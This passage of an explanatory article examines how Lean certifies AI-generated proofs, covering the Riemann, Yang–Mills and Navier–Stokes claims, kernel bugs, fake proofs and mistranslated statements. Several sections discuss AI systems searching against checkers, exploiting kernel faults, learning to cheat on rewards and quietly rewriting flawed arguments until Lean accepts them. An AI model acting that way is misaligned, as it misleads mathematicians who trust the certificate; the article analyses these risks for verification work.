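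Freivalds' test is harder to exploit because its error bound applies even to wrong matrix products designed to pass, and twenty rounds keep the chance of accepting one below one in a million. A search that submitted a billion wrong products could still get nearly a thousand through by luck, but running the test again with new random choices would almost certainly catch them all. Repeating the check would not fix a flaw like the one in the polygon problem, where the crowded polygon passes every time.

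A second, stricter check outside the search loop is a better defence there. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues scored candidates during the search by sampling values at a set of points, then recomputed the results afterwards with more points. The search never receives scores from the second check, so it cannot adapt to that check's flaws. The two checks can still share a flaw, since even a finer set of points can miss something between the points. And if the researchers adjust the set-up and rerun the search each time a result fails the second check, they gradually optimise against that check too.

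## How a proof nobody has read is certified

Mathematics has long had a strict way of checking proofs that is separate from finding them. A journal sends a new proof to referees, experts who read it and report whether it is correct. This works only if the referees can follow the argument, and by the end of the twentieth century some arguments were too long for them to follow. One of these arguments did much to bring computer checking into mathematics.

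### The proof that defeated its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres packs more tightly than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He broke the problem into thousands of cases and did much of the work by computer, so the *Annals of Mathematics* received some 300 pages of text along with gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees spent several years on it. The head of the panel then reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to try.

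The journal published the proof anyway. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, and in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole argument, including the calculations, in a form that proof assistants could check. He thought it might take twenty years, but he and about twenty collaborators finished in 2014.

Even a proof with no computer calculations can lack qualified referees. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts that nobody else knew Peter Scholze's subject well enough to vouch for his argument, so in 2020 the Fields Medal winner turned to people who write formal proofs. Half a year later, they told him it was correct. But Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told the magazine that formalising one page of a textbook takes days or weeks, even when the computer already has all the concepts.

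For most of its history, a formal proof was a certificate that was easy to check but very slow to produce. AI systems that write Lean have made formal proofs faster to produce.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject a program that puts one where the other belongs. Lean uses the same idea for logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement.

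A small example shows how this can settle infinitely many cases. Lean builds the counting numbers from 0 and an operation S, which gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Suppose we want to prove that 0 + n = n for every n. The rules don't give this directly, because they work on the number to the right of the plus sign, and n could be anything. The proof has two parts. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. For the second part, assume that 0 + n = n for some number n. The second rule turns 0 + S(n) into S(0 + n), and replacing 0 + n with n gives S(n), so the statement also holds for the next number.

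In Lean, the second part is a function that takes a number n and a proof of the statement for n, and returns a proof of the statement for S(n). If it returned a proof about any other number, the types would not match and Lean would reject it. The principle of induction, which comes with the definition of the counting numbers, combines the two parts into a proof for every n that Lean can check in a handful of steps.

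The program that does this checking is the *kernel*. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on how to build one, describes it as "the minimum amount of machinery" needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Everything else lies outside the kernel, including the commands that fill in routine steps and any AI system that writes the code. These can find a proof by any method, since the kernel checks only the finished proof. McConnell and colleagues recommend this arrangement for certifying algorithms, and here the formal proof is the certificate.

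A proof may also depend on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third says that when a proof turns each group of related objects into a single new object, related objects give the same one. A further axiom stands in for missing steps in an unfinished proof. According to Lean's reference manual, it can prove anything, so it should not appear in a finished proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which makes such gaps easy to find.

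Lean source code can also be misleading, because authors can invent notation and run their own programs while Lean processes a file. Mathematicians find these features useful, but someone could use them to make a false theorem look true. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from possibly deceptive ones. For the second kind, checkers work on an *export*, a data file that contains the finished definitions and proofs and runs no code. Anyone can write a program that reads this file, so there are now several independent kernels in different programming languages. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, having several is useful because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

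### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He published the proof only as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about 3,000 days to finish.

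Alpöge says serious work began on 6 October and the decisive step came on 15 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument, which settles a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

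In a footnote he wrote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He said he had withheld the written version because it was unreadable, and put its length at more than 250,000 pages. IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the page count was a joke and that he later apologised for it.

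Referees would have had nothing to read. The author could not vouch for every step, and he worked for the company whose product had found the proof, in the same week as its stock market debut. None of this matters to a kernel, which is why the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof by the following afternoon. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that most Lean projects build on.)

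### The four criteria

IT之家 (2026) reprints the communities' joint statement in full. The statement goes through four criteria from a post published on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

**The statement is correct.** Alpöge proved a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that he had not written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work that included it, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it. The zeta function takes complex numbers, and the hypothesis concerns where its value is zero. In Mathlib's version, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s (the part without the square root of −1) is 1/2. The exception for 1 looks odd to a mathematician because zeta has no value there. Lean requires a function to have a value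 everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the statement excludes that point.

**The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the library on their own machines without errors and got the same export file. This links the file the checkers examined to the code Alpöge published. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the export.

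**The code proves that statement.** A theorem can have the right name and the wrong content, for instance if the author has redefined one of its words without saying so. The communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Two independent tools, comparator and the compare function of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library exactly matches the statement in that file.

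**The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, as did the checkers con-leche and con-ron and several third-party checkers written in other programming languages. They all checked the inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of his own checks, and the joint statement refers readers to it. He compiled all 175,187 files. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the complete export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, passed every module. Its checks of five modules first stopped at a limit on the number of steps, which left them unfinished but found no error, and they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean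 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems he examined depend only on the three standard axioms.

Those theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. menow.fr points out that they do not cover every L-function, so Alpöge has not settled all versions of the hypothesis. When Sutherland updated his log on 22 November, the official kernel had accepted each module separately, but some complete runs were still in progress.

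Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. His assessment fits the evidence. The checks took a day, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat most of them.

### A prize with older rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, works more slowly. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has since moved the hypothesis to a list of "active" problems, and that its board can relax the publication rule on the advice of its scientific advisers. The move does not mean the proof has won the prize. Martin Bridson, the institute's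 president, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do. As of early December no journal had published a complete account that a person could read.

Even after many kernels have accepted a proof, the two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find errors of any kind. Acceptance by the field has usually also meant that enough people understood the argument, so the rules never had to separate confidence that a proof is correct from understanding of it. For a proof nobody has read, that confidence could come years before the understanding.

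### What the physicists had to do

A few weeks earlier OpenAI had handled a claim of similar size very differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that certain quantum field theories exist, in the mathematical sense. These theories describe the forces between particles, and physicists use them very successfully, but nobody had given them a fully rigorous mathematical foundation. One of them, Yang–Mills theory, is the subject of another Clay Institute prize problem. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI did not publish it but gave it to five physicists under David Gross, who would decide how to release it.

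Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that before releasing the proof, the committee's members "would like to be convinced that it is correct". For two weeks everyone else had to take OpenAI's word. A group of mathematicians who advise the company on releasing results called for immediate publication.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the proof about Yang–Mills theory and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked that the Lean formalisation matched the problem, but said of the long written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The five eminent physicists therefore relied on the computer to check the argument and checked only the statement themselves, much as the Lean community would soon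 do with the Riemann proof.

OpenAI had finished the Yang–Mills formalisation on 16 October, ten days before the announcement, according to its press release, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The comparison is therefore not a clean one between a claim with a certificate and a claim without. But nobody outside OpenAI could run the formalisation until the code was released, so until then the certificate was no more useful to them than having none. Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to produce explanatory documents from the code, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post by the Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit.

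OpenAI had also claimed proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, and for a theory that it called a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. These claims are closer to a long proof without a certificate. The committee gave in to the criticism and released the manuscript, along with assessments of both extra claims that Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls "highly incomplete". Woit is a fierce critic of the whole project and regards the manuscript as worthless, but he grants that when an AI-written mathematics paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, a reader knows there is something worthwhile in it. Without such a proof, the reader has to work through the pages to find out whether they contain anything worthwhile.

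Woit also disputes what the Yang–Mills theorem establishes. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, and Woit says OpenAI proved only the weak form. A kernel cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the Lean code.

### What has to be right

The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be right for a pass to mean what it seems to mean. For the Riemann proof it includes the following:

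- Mathlib's statement, with every definition it uses, has to express the Riemann hypothesis.
- Lean's logical rules and its three axioms have to be free of contradictions.
- At least one of the checkers that accepted the export has to apply those rules correctly.
- The tools that compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement have to work.
- The compilers, operating systems and processors have to run these programs faithfully.

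The list does not include Claude, Alpöge or his 17 million lines. It also excludes Mathlib's proofs, because the export contains the ones the theorem needs and the kernels check them along with everything else. The base is tiny compared with the proof, but people have found faults in it, several in the summer of 2026.

### Recorded faults

In 2022, an independent kernel caught a bug in the official one, which is how the system should work. The July 2026 faults were more troubling. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July, a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat were already available. Comparator was not vulnerable to this fault.

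A few days later Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean and nanoda had both accepted the disproof. It relied on a mistake in how the official kernel handled certain complicated definitions.

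Nanoda did not share that mistake. According to the release notes for the repair (Lean, 2026), Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, and the fault in the official kernel could get past comparator too. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a small example, according to the extracts that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

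The case shows how a second kernel helps. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated, an accidental flaw would pass both about once in a million. Those figures are invented, and they do not apply to someone who studies both kernels and puts an exploit for each in one proof. When an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, its errors fall somewhere between accidental flaws and deliberate exploits. It searches against the checker, as AlphaEvolve does, and may find a fault that nobody was looking for.

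A later fault, with a more reassuring outcome, made the official kernel build an incorrect rule for a specially constructed definition. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, part of a public set of test cases for kernels, records that the official kernel repeated the error when it replayed the exported proof, while kernels that independently built the rule rejected the proof.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents the best-known fake of the year, in which Lean apparently approves a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. The fake did not involve the kernel. The researchers had found an operation on text that gave one answer by its logical definition and a different answer when Lean ran it as compiled code. A proof that may use both answers contains a contradiction, and anything can be proved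 from a contradiction. If a statement P is true, then "P or Q" is true whatever Q is. If P is also false, then Q must be true, and Q can be Fermat's Last Theorem.

Proofs that use compiled code in this way depend on the whole compiler being correct, and Lean marks them with an extra axiom. The fake therefore had four axioms in its list, while an ordinary theorem has at most three. Anyone who looked at the list, as Sutherland did for the Riemann proof, would have seen the extra one.

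### Checkers with proofs of their own

*Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three ways to guard a proof assistant against faults: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps most with frequent, minor errors, but the faults that let a false theorem through are rare. Reimplementation has the weakness that Kumar exploited. Verification means proving mathematically that the checker never accepts a proof of something false.

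The joint statement stresses that con-leche and con-ron come with such proofs. The gain is similar to that of Freivalds' test over casting out nines. The guarantee covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody anticipated.

The guarantee is "relative to set theory", the usual foundation of mathematics, which means it holds if set theory is free of contradictions. Some such condition is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians worry about it, since a contradiction in set theory would undermine far more than one proof about prime numbers.

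Proving a checker correct still leaves practical gaps. The proof about the checker must itself be checked, normally with a proof assistant, whose kernel then also has to be trusted. The theorem also usually describes the program as written, while the computer runs a compiled version. The Fermat fake came from that kind of difference. The remaining risk comes from engineering rather than logic, and a false accept is very unlikely because a fault would have to affect the Riemann proof, con-leche's compiled code and all the other kernels together.

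A proof that a checker's logic is sound can also stop applying when the software changes. A mathematician proved in 2019 that Lean's logic was sound, but the developers later changed the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* notes that the proof no longer applies directly. A verified checker avoids this problem only if someone updates its proof whenever the program changes.

### A bet on the experts

Two specialists who disagree about how well this process will hold up have publicly bet $256, which the loser will pay to a charity of the winner's choice. One is a researcher in formal methods, and the other writes Lean tools for the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find. A subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count.

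His case rests on how companies train AI systems. Lean clearly accepts or rejects each attempt, so it is an attractive source of rewards, and systems trained on rewards regularly learn to cheat. He expects them to find faults in Lean in the same way, and to hide those faults well enough to get past a first look by experts.

His opponent agrees that more bugs will turn up and that AI systems will exploit them, but doubts that the exploits will stay hidden for two days. Experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look wrong under another kind of inspection. For example, if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary code and feeds it back to Lean, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could run that test on every definition in a library. Investigators can also take the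 export apart without running any of the author's code.

The Collatz disproof supports him to some extent, since people who reviewed it could tell that it cheated. But they had little to search through, and he concedes that a small exploit inside a huge library, such as one of 17 million lines, would be harder to spot. Verified checkers make such an exploit much less likely to succeed against anyone who runs them. They don't prevent the other way to win the bet, a valid proof of a subtly wrong statement, which he admits his analysis barely covers.

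## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

A valid proof can prove something other than the intended statement. Comparator checked the Riemann theorem against a reference statement, but a person or an AI system has to write that reference, and no kernel will detect a mistake in it. As AI systems do more of the proving, people who rely on the result have less to read, but the parts they still need to read matter more.

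### What a person still has to read

Miranda uses Fermat's Last Theorem to argue that this is a good trade. The theorem fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The proof is hundreds of pages long, and few people could audit it. With a proof in Lean, the reader only has to check the statement and the definitions and assumptions behind it, which Miranda says takes dramatically less work than checking the argument.

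OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, presents results found by an internal version of its Astra model on problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The manuscript is 249 pages long, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs published with it contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not disclose how many problems it spent that much on without success.

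Anyone who only wants to know whether the results are true can therefore skip most of the 249 pages and read ten or so formal statements, along with the definitions they use. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) takes roughly this position. Its writer does not claim to be qualified to judge the mathematics but discusses how OpenAI guarantees it. However, a "sorry" count of zero guarantees only that the proofs are finished, and it takes someone who knows the ten problems to judge whether the formal statements express them.

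Leo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, writes in his slides *Lean*, "The formal statement is the trust anchor." He expects AI to write proofs and code and even draft specifications, while people still read the specification and confirm that it is what they meant. No kernel can confirm this, because it would have to compare the statement with an intention that nobody has written down in Lean.

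### How a formal statement goes wrong

Many errors in formal statements come from familiar symbols that behave differently than expected. In Lean, dividing or subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) gives another natural number. Division drops the remainder and subtraction stops at zero, so 1/2 = 0 and 2 − 3 = 0.

Suppose somebody wants to formalise a conjecture that Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus made in 1948, which resisted proof for decades. It claims that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with

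4/n = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c.

For n = 5, for instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If the writer copies the formula into Lean and declares all the letters to be natural numbers, the result looks exactly like the conjecture. It also has a proof that takes four lines:

| n | 4/n in Lean's natural numbers | a, b, c | 1/a + 1/b + 1/c in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 |
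| 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 |

Every kernel would correctly accept this proof. The statement is true, but it isn't the conjecture. The fix is to make Lean treat the numbers as fractions before it divides. Converting the answer to a fraction afterwards doesn't help, because the division has already discarded the remainder. In Lean code, the two versions can differ by little more than the position of a bracket.

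Subtraction causes similar trouble. A programmer might specify that two sensor readings a and b differ by less than 10 by writing (a − b)² < 100. Squaring normally makes the order of subtraction irrelevant. But if a is 2 and b is 1000, Lean computes 2 − 1000 = 0, so the condition holds.

An error can also be in the assumptions. If a theorem about a natural number n begins by assuming n < 0, no number satisfies the assumption, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. That contradiction is easy to spot, but one spread over several assumptions is harder to see. Jason Rute (2025) opened a discussion among Lean users called *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, where he mentions putting contradictory assumptions before a theorem as a simple way to make a proof look believable when it isn't.

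The dangerous mistakes in a formal statement are those that make it easier to prove, since mistakes that make it false or harder to prove tend to come to light when the proof fails. In February 2026, Tao warned that a Lean certificate written by AI without an expert's supervision can be unsatisfactory or even worthless. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious programs that run while Lean processes the file, though the tools described in the last section can detect much of this. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality, which he considers a particular risk when AI also wrote the statement. He also pointed to guidance from the website that collects Erdős's problems, which had been receiving AI-generated proofs for several months.

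Searching through many problems at once makes this worse. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale test of AI proof search on open problems. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system of this kind works through 1,000 formal statements of open problems, of which 970 are correct and 30 have an error that makes them easy. The system proves all 30 easy ones and, because the real problems are hard, only 10 of the others. Three-quarters of its 40 proofs then miss the intended question, although 97% of the statements were correct. The same effect occurred with AlphaEvolve, except that the loophole was in the scoring code instead of the question.

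### Who writes the reference statement

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had examined its formal version before anyone claimed a proof. In the discussion that Rute began, the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguishes claims about well-known conjectures from claims about a lemma in a new preprint. He writes that an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. He suggests leaving that problem aside for now.

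Lean users have therefore proposed "challenge files", which state an open problem in Lean and leave the proof blank. A trusted person writes the file, and comparator then checks any submitted proof against it. This stops whoever submits a proof from choosing a convenient statement, but Rute himself notes that the challenge file could be wrong.

Short statements can also depend on long definitions. Joseph Myers, another contributor to the same discussion, pointed out that Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of open problems written in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib. Miranda says a person has to check the definitions too, but for some problems they are much longer than the one line that made Fermat's theorem an attractive example.

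Myers describes building confidence in a definition by proving enough basic facts about it to show that it behaves as intended. A statement can be tested in the same way. Anyone who asked for a, b and c in the faulty version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture with n = 5 would get 2, 2 and 2, and would see at once that 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 is not 4/5. Such tests are partial checks, but they take little effort and can catch the kind of error that a kernel cannot detect.

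The worst recorded failure came in spring 2026, when Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing some 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined a book for which Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements, and wrote that he could not find a single accurate one. Another user, Brian Nugent, wrote that the system had proved exactly the algebraic geometry that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked that the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems. These are the judgments of a few readers in an online discussion, and they didn't review all 26 books. They did find the faults quickly, though, in declarations that had all passed Lean.

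### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026, AI became fast at *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported in June that AI was finishing almost every formalisation task he set for a number theory project within hours. A few weeks earlier, such tasks had taken weeks for volunteers who knew both the mathematics and Lean.

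The most prominent use so far came three months later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a flow that begins smoothly always stays smooth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the answer is no. A group of about 10,000 AI agents had found a vortex that tightens and speeds up until the fluid moves infinitely fast after a finite time. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

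The exact statement matters in this case too. The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D. A proof of A or B would show that solutions stay smooth, and a proof of C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. Without that force, the fluid would stay at rest, so the construction does not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. The summary "fluids can blow up" leaves out this condition.

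OpenAI published a written paper along with the Lean code, and describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not checked the paper.

"Autoformalisation" is used for two different tasks. In the first, someone has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and the AI uses the paper's proof as a guide to produce a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI translates the text itself, so that each definition, lemma and step in Lean has the same meaning as the original. Completing the first task doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct, because the AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it, and it has a reason to do so if the paper contains an error.

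Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school-level problem. They gave ChatGPT a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the written proof was still wrong.

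People often find mistakes when they formalise proofs by hand. de Moura describes how Tao found a small bug in one of his own papers when Lean rejected a step that needed n − 3 > 0, because he knew only that n > 2. The inequality fails for n = 3, and Tao added a footnote to the published paper. An AI system that only has to produce an accepted proof could repair the same step without telling anyone, and the mistake would stay in the paper.

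### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in OpenAI's proof in detail. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an equation in terms of the input function. The bound involves derivatives, which describe how fast a function changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. According to the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the related Lean theorems use m + 5.

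The reason is a difference in method. Both arguments split the input into waves of different frequencies k. A bound on r derivatives of the input makes the wave at frequency k shrink at least as fast as 1/kʳ. Taking m derivatives of the output multiplies each wave by up to kᵐ, and solving the equation adds one more factor of k. Each wave then contributes at most about k^(m + 1 − r), and the total over all frequencies has to be finite. Because the waves are in two dimensions, the number of them near frequency k grows in proportion to k.

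With r = m + 4, each wave contributes about 1/k³. There are about k waves near frequency k, so together they contribute about 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k is finite. By this estimate, the paper's count of four is enough. With r = m + 5, the contributions shrink faster, so their sum is also finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that needs an extra power of k. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the paper's, because it assumes more about the input to reach the same conclusion, and Lean has not confirmed the paper's version.

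The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. This bound helps prove that the difference between two solutions with the same starting conditions is zero. OpenAI's paper gives a bound that depends on the radius R of a region and on B, a measure of how large the difference is there. The Lean version also depends on A, a measure of how steeply the difference varies. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but not A in terms of B, so one cannot remove A from the Lean version to recover the paper's.

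The paper cites a known theorem about certain operations on functions, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and an extra derivative, which introduces A. A formal proof can use a theorem only after somebody has formalised it, so an AI system may well have found the detour easier. The Lean version is better in one respect, because it holds at every moment in time, whereas the paper's bound allows exceptions at a negligible set of moments.

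Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem itself, and they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They compared the two versions for only a small part of a long argument, with help from ChatGPT, and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. After a preliminary look, they also expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

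None of this weakens the case that the blow-up theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to use the paper. A researcher who applies Lemma 8.6 to another problem, where the input has exactly m + 4 derivatives, may believe that a computer has checked the lemma. The computer checked a different lemma, so she has only the written proof to rely on. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same refereeing as any other.

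Checkers that show more of their work may help. Thierry Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a small proof checker that reports which definitions it had to open at each step. A reader can compare the report with a detailed written proof. If the text treats a step as obvious but the checker had to open dozens of definitions, the formal proof may differ from the written one there. Coquand cites the translation problem as a use for his reports, but he warns that even a report that matches the text cannot rule out a different argument or a wrongly translated statement.

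### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem for every case.

Their argument starts from a passage in an imaginary textbook. The textbook's author picks a polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but there may be no such n, in which case r doesn't exist.

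If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n leaves it without a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the equation even though the original text doesn't define a number.

A faithful translator would have to know whether n exists, which can be hard to determine even with a device that solves the halting problem. For any single n, the device could determine whether the equation has a solution, because a program that tries every combination of x₁ to xₖ stops exactly when it finds one. Checking n = 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually find an n with no solution if there is one, but the search would never end if every equation has a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no way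 of using the device works for every polynomial once k is at least 9. They also show that more elaborate definitions of n lead to problems that are harder still, by any number of steps.

The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It concerns a translator that must always answer correctly for every member of an infinite family of texts, which no translator needs to do. A translator can decline when it can't tell, or ask the author, who normally defines something because there is reason to think it exists. Similarly, no program can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers, but AI systems still prove theorems.

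The textbook passage also has a practical remedy, which is to require the translator either to prove that n exists before using it or to add "if such an n exists" to the formal statement. The search for a proof might never end, but it would not end in a false pass. The added condition is not in the text, but a reader is more likely to notice it than a silent 0. The errors in Meta's textbooks came from careless translation, and Lean users found them without having to solve an undecidable problem. Those errors and the mismatched lemmas are better reasons for caution than the theorem is.

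### What the theorem about zlib leaves out

The same question arises for software, because a specification usually covers only some of what a program does. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes returns the original.

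The theorem proves that compressing and then decompressing any file up to a certain size returns the original. No set of tests could establish that, since there are far too many possible files. But the theorem does not cover larger files or the time the program takes. It doesn't even require compression, since a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor did not produce, such as a damaged file or one that an attacker has built. Tests can catch some of these failures, and a longer specification could rule out others, but it would give people more to read.

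The blog kirancodes.me describes a weekend test of the Lean version, lean-zip, by a Claude agent. The agent used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and this error affected every version of Lean up to then. The agent also found that a crafted file could stop the program from working by exploiting lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified.

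Verification did well here, because the faults were all outside the code it covered. But a user runs the whole program, and an attacker can choose which part to attack. Files from strangers reach the parser before the decompressor. The runtime is part of the trusted base, as the compiler was in the fake proof of Fermat's theorem, so anyone who takes the theorem as a guarantee about the running program has to trust the runtime too.

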